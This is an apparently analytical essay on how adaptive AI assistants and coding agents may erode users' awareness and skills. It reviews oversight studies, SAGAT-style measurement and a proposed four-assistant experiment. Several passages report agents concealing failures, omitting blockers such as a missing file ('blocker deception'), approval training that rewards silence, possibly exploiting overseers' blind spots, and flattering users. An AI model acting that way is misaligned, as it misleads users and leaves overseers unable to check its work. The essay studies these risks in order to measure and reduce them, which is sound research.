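The simplest way for an assistant to adapt to a user is to store preferences. It keeps notes such as "works in Python" or "likes short answers" and reads them before it replies. A user who can see these notes can correct them. But a note about style can also affect what the user learns, because an assistant that keeps its answers short has to leave something out, and it could easily leave out a remark about a side effect.

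An assistant can also infer what the user wants. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra uses context to fill routine gaps in instructions and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't answer, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for a reply on consequential decisions. This combines management by exception with management by consent, and the model judges which decisions are consequential. It would probably treat whether to repeat a failed request as a routine gap. Unless the agent reports how it filled the gap, the programmer may not know there was a decision to make.

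The third way is training on approval. Companies commonly train models on people's ratings, and may also count a user's acceptance of an agent's work as a success. This adapts a model to users in general more than to any one user, but it can reward the model for staying silent.

Suppose an agent can't find a file it needs and uses last year's version instead. If it says so, users accept the work 70% of the time. If it says nothing, they accept the work unless they check and discover the substitution. If they check a fraction *c* of the time, they accept the silent version at a rate of 1 − *c*, so silence earns more approval whenever

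1 − *c* > 0.7, or *c* < 0.3.

When users check half the time, the honest report is approved more often than silence, 70% to 50%. When they check one time in ten, silence is approved more often, 90% to 70%. Counting approval as success therefore favors silence when users rarely check, even if nobody at the company wants that result.

Users can read and delete stored notes and ask an agent which assumptions it made, but they can't inspect or switch off what a model learned from other people's approval.

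### The argument that the old problems carry over

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the most direct case that agents will affect their users the way automation affected operators, an argument they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draws on other people's research and reports no new experiments.

The problem starts with the user having to supervise the agent while trying to get his own work done. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after a while he grants it without paying attention to what he is approving. Mitchell and colleagues call this *approval fatigue*. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than he can read them. Because it does the work, he gets less practice and becomes a worse judge of the results. If the company then trains the next model on his careless approvals, that model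 may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and he will check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent could adapt to its overseer's blind spots. It could learn what the overseer is unlikely to inspect, and choose its plans, explanations or timing to keep problems out of sight. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files, but they present adaptation to blind spots as a risk, not as something researchers have observed.

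*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extends Bainbridge's list and reaches similar conclusions. The first of Endsley's five ironies, that AI is "still not that intelligent", is less true than it was, but most of the others get worse as the technology improves. She argues that the more adaptive an AI system is, the harder it is to understand. People build a mental model of the system from experience, and when it learns something new, they may not notice that their model is out of date.

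Another of Endsley's ironies concerns people's ability to compensate for poor situational awareness. Someone who has lost track of a situation can slow down and look for more information, but only if she realises she has lost track. Endsley cites her own meta-analysis of 37 studies, in which people's ratings of their awareness were barely related to objective measures of it. She also describes a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both groups could be right, since a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more at some moments and stop paying attention at others.

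Endsley thinks natural language makes the problem worse. People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether anything contradicts it, and a chatbot's fluent answer can hide all three. In the programmer's case, a summary could read the same whether the agent had solved every problem properly or had guessed.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also dispute that better explanations will solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely and an explanation can itself lead someone to accept a wrong result.

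These are reasonable replies, but the evidence behind the argument is uneven. For the decline of skills and critical thinking, Mitchell and colleagues cite a good deal of recent work on AI, some of it based on self-reports. For the loss of situational awareness, they rely on Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, in which people worked with an expert system. The claim that agents reduce their users' awareness is therefore still mostly an inference from older systems.

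### How developers supervise coding agents

Samir Passi co-wrote both that paper and an interview study it cites as evidence. In the interview study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they supervised their coding agents. All of the developers used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them every day.

The developers hardly ever watched an agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning while it was running, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a job that took unusually long. But they did a lot of preparation, writing standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, drafting plans with it and splitting big jobs into small ones. So they often had a good idea of what the agent was supposed to do without necessarily knowing what it did.

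Most of their checking came afterwards, when they faced large amounts of code that they hadn't written. One said that his or her understanding of such code was "very surface level", and that even a change as small as a font size had taken quite a while. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers coped by using four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
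- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they knew little about the subject themselves.

The code that repeats payments could get past all four checks. The plan doesn't mention it, the tests pass unless one simulates a slow payment service, and the code looks careful at a glance. The programmer is also weak in this area, so he has less reason to question it. One developer gave two different agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, but agents trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

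One developer read and approved every line of code, because colleagues made decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think that nobody can follow everything an agent does and that people will always settle for checks that seem good enough, so they don't regard the developers who took shortcuts as lazy.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier not to watch the agents work. The researchers recorded what the developers said about their own understanding, but didn't test it or compare these developers with others who wrote their own code. The study is good evidence that people supervise agents loosely, but weaker evidence that using agents causes them to understand less.

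Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies for approval fatigue. A company could decide in advance what an agent may do without asking, so that the agent asks only about decisions that need a person's judgement. The agent could also finish a whole unit of work and show all the changes together, so that the user can see how they relate. Both would reduce the number of requests, but the first would also let the agent do more without the user hearing about it, so it would need good reporting afterwards.

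### What programmers learn when AI helps them

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what people understood instead of asking them. Their experiment at the AI company Anthropic had 52 people learn Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them knew the Python programming language, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

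Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average than those who had not, or about 15% of the marks (Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 17%). If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person without AI did better than about 77% of the people who had it. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. However, everyone who had it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

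The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves, which probably taught them how to find them. This resembles what the first position predicts for the controller, since in both cases help removes mistakes that a person would have learned from. The resemblance is only partial, because the people with the assistant knew they were getting help and had to ask for it.

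Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted them into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
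| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows had the assistant write their code, and the main difference was that those in the first row then asked questions about it. They scored 86%, compared with 39% for those in the fourth row, and took less than five minutes longer. But the two rows included only six people, who chose for themselves how to work. People who ask follow-up questions might have learned more anyway.

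Most people in the experiment were fairly engaged, and 21 of the 25 whose recordings the researchers could watch asked the assistant to explain something. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect people to learn even less from agents, which don't require them to think through one question after another. The experiment didn't test that, and a quiz about a set of tools is weak evidence of whether someone knows what an agent is doing at a given moment.

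Other trials have produced mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. People with ChatGPT also monitored their own work less. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's performance while they had it but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once they had to work alone. The drop was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

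### When people come away knowing more

AI help doesn't have to leave people knowing less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with access did better than about 61% of those without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they lost access. As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude from this comparison that asking for explanations caused the gain.

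Unlike an autopilot, an agent can answer questions about its work. A programmer who comes back from lunch can ask what changed, what the agent assumed and which part is most likely to break. Some of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study already did something like this. One had the agent trace how data moved through a large set of changes and draw a diagram, then used it to check that the main parts were there and properly connected. Endsley cites two meta-analyses in which showing people more about what an AI system was doing improved their awareness and helped them stay in the loop. In the drone experiment by Das, Demberg and Feit, people also caught more problems when an assistant concentrated on what they didn't already know.

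An agent that has learned a person's weak spots would be well placed to do this. The programmer's agent could add one sentence to its summary: "This code repeats failed requests, which could charge a customer twice if the payment service is slow." The agent would have to volunteer this warning, because he is unlikely to ask about something he tends to forget.

### Agents that leave out what went wrong

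OpenAI's tests of its own models suggest that agents can't yet be relied on to tell people when something blocks their work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem as "blocker deception". Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

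A user who isn't told about a missing file has a false picture of the work, however attentive they are. It is encouraging that instructions helped so much, because this suggests that developers can prevent at least some of this silence without making the agent less useful, as those who care most about visibility would expect. But the tests measured what models reported, not what people understood, and nothing suggests that the models left things out to suit a particular user. The results are therefore direct evidence about silence, but they apply to silent compensation only by analogy.

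Agreeable models can mislead users about the users themselves as well as about the task. Mitchell and colleagues summarise a 2026 *Science* paper in which Cheng and colleagues found that such models endorsed users' behaviour more often than people judging the same situations did, but users preferred and trusted the agreeable models more. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found some in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less well matched to reality. Users rated those conversations favourably. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) also warn that an overly accommodating agent can create false confidence.

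An agent that praises a programmer's code and also quietly repairs it misleads him in two ways about his own abilities. However, the research on agreeable models mostly concerns personal judgements. A programmer will learn that his code is flawed when it crashes, while someone who makes a bad decision about a friend may not realise it was bad.

### Skill, comprehension and live awareness

The studies of language models measure different kinds of knowledge, and few measure situational awareness. The trials that test people after taking the AI away measure skill or learning. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered how a set of tools works, which is knowledge a programmer would carry from one project to the next. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study described how well they understood particular pieces of code that an agent had written, which is closer to comprehension of a current situation.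 The researchers in these studies did not interrupt people at work to ask what the agent was doing, had changed or would do next.

These studies offer even less evidence about personalisation. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone in the AI group the same assistant, with no history of the person using it. Their experiment, like Fan's and Contractor and Reyes's, compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so any effect of fitting the help to one person remains unknown. The evidence that people learn less when they hand over the thinking is fairly good, and it supports the first position's view of practice. But it provides almost no basis for judging whether an agent that knows its user makes the loss larger or smaller.

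### What the law asks of the person in charge

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Mitchell and colleagues summarise Article 14 as saying that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, and intervene in, override or reverse what it does. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that companies will have to ensure their overseers have enough situational awareness to resist over-reliance.

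The Act became law in 2024 and set August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to as late as December 2027 for many of them, so a company has to check which date now applies to its system. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Article 14 may not apply directly to the controller's assistant either, because aviation has its own safety rules, but it is still a useful standard for that assistant.

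An assistant that changed flight paths and kept no record would fail to meet Article 14, because the controller can't interpret or reverse an instruction she doesn't know about. The assistant in the example is a harder case, because Article 14 is about what a system's design enables people to do, and she can open the list and overrule anything on it. The assistant's makers could argue that this is enough and that the law doesn't oblige her to look.

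Their argument is weaker for the profile. Under Article 14, overseers should also understand what a system can and can't do. This assistant's behavior depends largely on what it has inferred about her, and the list doesn't include that. To meet the standard, its makers would at least have to show her the profile and tell her when it changes.

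## How the loss could be measured

Showing the controller her profile would reveal what the assistant has inferred about her, but not whether she still knows her traffic. Joint performance can't establish that either, because a good assistant can hide the loss thoroughly, as some invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose the assistant resolves 98% of climbing conflicts, and its misses are independent of hers. When it is introduced, she would catch 90% of them in time by herself. A year later, out of practice, she would catch only 70% of climbing conflicts.

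| | Missed per 1,000 if she worked alone | Missed per 1,000 with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant arrives | 100 | 2 |
| A year later | 300 | 6 |

Her own misses have tripled, but a supervisor comparing the sector before and after the assistant would see missed conflicts fall from 100 to 6 per 1,000. The record also shows the rise from 2 to 6, but at 24 climbing conflicts a shift, 1,000 conflicts take about 42 shifts, and a supervisor could easily attribute four extra misses in that time to chance. This rise becomes harder to detect as the assistant improves.

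O'Hara and Higgins call measures of joint success "not diagnostic" for this reason. Even in ordinary tasks, performance is a rough guide to awareness. Endsley's review of 243 studies found an average correlation of 0.46 between the two, but the average included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) restored the omitted results for 38 of the review's papers, and the average fell to 0.29. A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26, with individual results plausibly ranging from −0.15 to 0.60. At 0.26, differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variance in performance. This gives some support to those who think awareness is the wrong thing to worry about, and it is a good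 reason to measure how people cope as well as what they know.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

The best-known version of the freeze probes that Bowers and colleagues used is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers pause a simulation without warning, hide the displays and compare people's answers with what was actually happening. The controller might have to answer questions like these:

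- Which aircraft are climbing? (perception)
- Why has this aircraft stopped climbing? (comprehension)
- Which two aircraft will come too close in the next five minutes if nobody acts? (projection)

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring awareness. It recommends SAGAT as the best current method, provided researchers follow the published procedure. Participants should have three to five practice runs. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the scenario, with later ones at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should not add the scores for the three levels of awareness into one.

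Scoring the controller separately on the traffic the assistant handles matters just as much. If the assistant handles climbing aircraft, one question in five is about them, and her accuracy on those questions falls from 70% to 50%, her overall score falls by only four points. A researcher who reported only the overall score would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

Freeze probes have several known faults. They rely on memory, but a controller may not bother to memorise an altitude she can read off the screen. The questions can also draw her attention to what they ask about. If researchers keep asking about climbing aircraft, she will start to watch them, which reverses part of the loss the probes were meant to detect. Experts have to write new questions for each job, and researchers cannot blank a controller's radar screen while she is directing real aircraft.

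Scores on questions about the present and the future may even relate to performance in opposite ways. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) reports a simulator test of 12 experienced control instructors. Those who answered more freeze-probe questions about the future correctly had less work left to do at the end of the scenario, as one would hope, but those who answered more about the present correctly had more left. With 12 people and three questions of each kind, this could be chance. It is still a reason to avoid a test made up mostly of questions about the present, because a controller could do well on it with no idea what the assistant was about to do.

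### Asking while the work goes on

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso developed with other colleagues, leaves the displays on and the traffic moving. In the 1999 study, the controller's telephone line rang, and a researcher asked, for example, which of two aircraft was lower. The time she took to pick up indicated how busy she was, and the time she took to answer indicated how well she knew the situation. Controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about 4 more to answer.

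Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM. The two methods predicted performance equally well, but SAGAT detected 94% of the differences in awareness that researchers had expected to find, while SPAM detected 64%. SPAM also disturbed people's work or raised their workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, while SAGAT did so in none of 11.

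The 94% comes only from 64 studies that had used SAGAT as intended, and across all 152 studies the figure was 85.5%. The 94% is also calculated as if every expected difference were real, so a method could score well by confirming what researchers already believed. Moens and colleagues note that all the evidence they found for SAGAT's validity came from reviews by its inventor, though those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many people.

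SPAM's other main fault is that people can wait for a quiet moment to answer, so the researcher learns least about the busiest moments. People can also look the answer up, but that may be useful in the controller's case. If she can't say during a freeze which aircraft the assistant is holding, but finds them on its list within three seconds when the screen is on, she has lost little as long as the list keeps working. If she fails both tests, she knows neither the answer nor where to find it. Supporters of distributed awareness would care mostly about the second result, and anyone worried about a sudden failure would care about the first. I expect silent compensation to produce the first result far more often, since the list is always available.

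### Asking people how aware they are

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. In the most popular method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how much attention the task demanded, how much attention they had to spare and how well they understood the situation. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found that such ratings barely track objective measures, and Moens and colleagues report that they seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. MAHALO's single rating of whether controllers understood the advice may have the same problem.

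Silent compensation makes this worse because people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness more highly, regardless of how much they knew. The assistant makes the controller's shifts go well, so her ratings could rise even as she knows less.

Confidence ratings are more useful when researchers collect them alongside answers to questions about the situation. In a method called QUASA, people judge whether a statement about the situation is true and say how sure they are. If an air traffic controller is 90% sure of each of 20 answers about climbing traffic and gets 12 right, she is badly overconfident. A controller who gets the same 12 right but is only 60% sure of each knows no more about the traffic, but she is more likely to check because she knows she might be wrong.

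### Gaze and brain activity

Sensors don't interrupt anyone and could in principle measure situational awareness during a real shift. Eye tracking is the most common choice, but it mainly shows where people look, which relates to perception. Of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation between those scores and at least one measure of gaze. Workload, emotion and lighting also affect the readings.

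In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) tried to predict all three levels of awareness. They had 31 people run a simulated aircraft's systems for 24 minutes while wearing six kinds of sensor, two for brain activity and one each for eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions. The researchers built models to predict the participants' scores from the sensor data, then tested the models on data they had held back. In the table, 0 means a model did no better than guessing the average score, and 1 would be perfect.

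| | One model using all the sensors | A separate model for each sensor, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| All three together | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Most of the models' accuracy came from eye movements and brain activity measured at the scalp, and a model with only those two reached 0.48 for overall awareness. The models clearly detected a real pattern, because they outperformed all 50 versions built from shuffled scores. Smith and colleagues don't think the models are accurate enough yet to guide a machine in real time.

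Even these figures may overstate the method's performance. Every participant contributed data for both building and testing the models, so the results don't show how well the method would work on someone new. The scores were also running averages over three freezes, so a held-back score could overlap with scores used to build the model.

In *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers Based on Eye-Tracking and Heart Rate Data*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a much better fit of 0.78 for 36 instructors and trainees directing simulated airport traffic by camera. But they were predicting SPAM scores, and response speed made up 30% of each score, so the two results aren't comparable. Controllers who looked more often at each part of the display tended to have lower scores, perhaps because they were searching without a plan. Like the circuit-board experiment, this suggests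 that looking at something often doesn't prove awareness of it.

### Changing the help and watching what happens

Researchers can use questions and sensors to measure what the controller knows while the assistant is working. They can also change what the assistant does and see how she copes. Four tests of this kind suit an assistant that adapts to one person.

A *planted fault* is a problem that researchers create on purpose, such as a climbing conflict that the assistant would normally resolve but has been told to leave alone. Researchers record whether she notices it and how long she takes. Durso and colleagues planted faults in two of their scenarios by having the people who played the pilots make mistakes, such as reading back an instruction wrongly. The instructors were working without automation and still caught only about half of these mistakes. A missed fault therefore proves little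 unless researchers know how often the same person caught similar faults before working with the assistant.

Controllers who caught many faults when working alone weren't especially good at catching them when working with an assistant controller, and none of the awareness measures predicted how many they would catch alone. With only four scored faults in each scenario, chance could hide a real connection. Planting more faults in each scenario creates another problem, because a controller who keeps finding faults will stop relying on the assistant. Planting one or two per person and testing many people is better.

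In a *withdrawal test*, the assistant stops without warning and the person carries on alone. Emken and colleagues did this when they suddenly removed the walking robot's push, and Endsley and Kiris did it when their expert system failed. For the controller, researchers could count the conflicts she notices late or misses in the first ten minutes after the assistant stops, along with any instructions she gives that clash with what it left unfinished.

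A poor result could mean that she has lost track of the traffic or lost her skill at resolving climbing conflicts. To tell these apart, researchers could pause the traffic at the moment of withdrawal and give half the participants a full briefing. If the briefing restores their performance, they mostly lacked knowledge of the situation, and if they still do badly, they have probably lost skill.

A *partner swap* replaces the assistant that has adapted to a person with a standard one that gives as much help but knows nothing about them. The swap measures how much the person depends on help that fits them, rather than on help in general, which withdrawal measures. Game-playing agents that trained together failed most of the time with unfamiliar partners, and people could show a milder form of this problem. Any new partner takes getting used to, so a comparison group that has always had a standard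 assistant should also switch to a different standard one.

The simplest test is to *ask what the assistant has been correcting*. After a shift, a researcher asks the operator roughly how many conflicts the assistant resolved, what kind they were and why it resolved those and not others. If she says five and the log shows 24, she has a poor idea of how the work is divided. The researcher could also show her a list of real and made-up corrections to test whether she recognises those she can't recall, as Findlater and McGrenere did with menu commands. This test needs no simulator and endangers nobody. But she learns from the question that the assistant has been correcting something, so only her first answer is fully informative.

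### Counting what the assistant absorbs

The assistant's log could give an early warning if it records more than the number of instructions. For each conflict, it should record when the conflict became detectable, when the assistant acted, whether the controller had already reacted, and whether she saw the log entry.

It is easy to calculate the share of slips the assistant absorbs when the controller has already made them, such as by clearing an aircraft to an occupied level. If she made 20 slips, and the assistant corrected 18 before she reacted, she corrected one herself and neither corrected the last, the assistant absorbed 90%.

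Late noticing is harder to count, since the conflicts she would have caught in time on her own can't be read from the log. In a simulator, the assistant could hold back on some conflicts at random and step in only at a safe limit. Suppose she works 20 simulated shifts a month with 24 climbing conflicts in each, and the assistant holds back on one in six.

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
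| Conflicts the assistant resolved at once | 400 | 400 |
| Held-back conflicts she caught in time | 64 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Estimated number of the 400 she would have missed | 80 | 160 |

The assistant's workload hasn't changed, but the errors it absorbs have doubled. These estimates serve the same purpose as the valve's position in the tank example. They are fairly rough, since 48 out of 80 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 71%. Holding conflicts back also gives her practice, which is good for her but slightly reduces the loss being measured.

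### An experiment with four assistants

Nobody has yet combined these measures to test an assistant like the controller's. In such an experiment, each participant would first control simulated traffic alone, so that researchers could find out which kind of conflict that person tends to notice late. Each participant would then work with one of four assistants for several weeks. Every assistant would keep a list of its instructions that participants could open, and would let participants overrule it.

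- The *fixed* assistant resolves half of the conflicts of one kind, which researchers choose at random for each person. It never changes.
- The *adapted* assistant learns which kind of conflict the person notices late and resolves those conflicts without alerting anyone.
- The *yoked* assistant copies the amount and timing of the help that someone in the adapted group received. Researchers pair people with different weak spots, so the help fits the partner instead of the person getting it.
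- The *reporting* assistant works like the adapted one but also announces each correction in a short message.

Comparing the adapted and yoked groups isolates the effect of fitting help to the person, because both get the same amount of silent help. Comparing the adapted and reporting groups isolates the effect of silence. Comparing the yoked and fixed groups comes closest to isolating the effect of the amount of help. Neither assistant fits its user, but the yoked group's help also changes over time. Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2003) used a yoked group in the same way to test automation that responded to each person's brain activity.

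The yoking can't be exact, because two people who start with the same traffic will give different instructions and soon have different traffic. The yoked assistant can copy the number, kind and rough timing of the conflicts the other assistant resolved, but not the individual instructions.

The main measure would be how accurately people answer freeze-probe questions about the kind of traffic their assistant handles, adjusted for their accuracy before they had the assistant. Researchers would score questions about the remaining traffic separately and end with a planted fault and a withdrawal test. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues also measured awareness, workload and failure detection in the same experiments. The four positions predict different results on these measures.

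| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent compensation reduces awareness | The adapted group knows less than the yoked group about the traffic its assistant handles. Reports restore perception more than comprehension. | The two groups know equally much and cope equally well after withdrawal. |
| Adaptive automation keeps people engaged | The adapted group knows more than the fixed and yoked groups about the rest of the traffic, because the help goes where people need it. | Its workload is lower, but it knows no more about the rest. |
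| People need to see and direct the adaptation | The reporting group knows clearly more than the adapted group, including why the assistant acted. | People read the reports but know no more. |
| Lost awareness is the wrong worry | Groups may differ on the questions but cope about equally well with the fault and the withdrawal. | Groups that know less also cope worse. |

Those who expect harm and those who stress visibility both predict that reports will help. Those who expect harm predict a smaller benefit, because they think a message can't replace working through a conflict.

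The experiment is less fair to supporters of adaptive automation, which returns work to people. To test their view properly, researchers would need a fifth group whose assistant returned the conflicts during quiet periods.

### How many people it would take

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% in one group to 60% in another. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. If every answer were independent, the number of answers each group needs would be

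*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. With accuracy rates of 0.7 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 answers per group.

But answers from the same person aren't independent, because someone who is paying attention will tend to get several right. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's answers are. If each person gives *m* answers, the researchers have to multiply the number of answers by the design effect:

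design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs 353 × 2.9, or about 1,024 answers. That takes 52 people per group, or 208 people for four groups.

Asking more questions helps less than one might expect.

| Answers per person | People per group |
|---|---|
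| 10 | 68 |
| 20 | 52 |
| 40 | 44 |
| 100 | 39 |

The researchers need at least 36 people per group no matter how many questions they ask, because extra answers from the same people don't show how other people would respond. Twenty questions per person on the traffic the assistant handles is about right in practice. Three freezes with 14 questions each, half of them on that traffic, provide 21.

The estimate of 52 people per group depends on the correlation, which researchers would have to check in a pilot study. If it were 0.2, each group would need 85 people. Testing three comparisons also creates three chances of a false positive. If researchers divide the 5% false-positive rate among the comparisons, each group needs 69 people at the original correlation. Adjusting for people's scores before they had the assistant would reduce this number.

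Few studies in this field are close to that size. The 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined had a median of 24 participants. A study with 24 people in two groups, each giving 20 answers, would have only about a 27% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%. Failing to detect a loss would therefore be very weak evidence that there was none.

The planted fault provides even less information because each person contributes only one result. With 52 people per group, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about 26 percentage points or more, such as from 70% to 44%.

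Finding 208 qualified controllers would be difficult, since MUFASA had 16 and MAHALO 34. Researchers could test students on a simpler task first, then repeat the most important comparison with professionals at several control centres. They would need both groups, as the dispute over the Halden experiment shows.

### Repeated sessions and the ethics of planted faults

Researchers would need more than one session to measure the loss, because the assistant needs time to learn about the person and the person needs time to change. Suppose someone is late to notice 40% of conflicts involving climbing aircraft. After observing 24 of these conflicts, whether noticed late or not, the assistant could only estimate that the true rate is between about 20% and 60%. Researchers would also have to check that the assistant's profile of the person correctly predicts how they handle new conflicts. Otherwise,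 they might repeat MAHALO's difficulty with poorly fitted advice.

A reasonable schedule would be one session without the assistant, then two sessions a week with it for eight weeks, with freeze probes in the first, fourth and eighth weeks. Testing more often would teach people what to watch. Researchers should withdraw the assistant at the end, since people who have seen it stop once will expect it to stop again. They could then leave it off for several sessions to see how quickly people recover. Recovery took only a few steps in the two-learner model, but nobody knows how long a controller would need. A short handover period might be enough protection if she recovers within minutes, but she would need regular practice without the assistant if recovery takes weeks.

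Researchers shouldn't plant these faults in live air traffic, because passengers haven't agreed to take part and the test works only if the controller might miss a real conflict. A colleague standing by to intervene would reduce the danger, but that safeguard could also fail. Researchers can still log live work, ask controllers afterwards what the assistant corrected, and replay a recorded shift in a simulator with a fault added.

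Researchers running simulator tests can't tell participants exactly what the assistant is doing, because the test requires it to act silently. They can warn participants beforehand that it may act without alerting them and may fail at some point, then explain the rest afterwards. The profile also records what each controller does badly. Her employer could use it to discipline her, or an investigator could use it to blame her after an accident, so participants need a firm promise that neither will see it.

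Programmers could take most of these tests during their ordinary work at much lower risk. Researchers could remove the error handling from a separate copy of a programmer's project, replace his agent for a day with one that has no memory of him, or ask him which parts of the program repeat failed requests. If he doesn't notice that the error handling is gone, he loses only some time, as long as the copy isn't connected to any customers.
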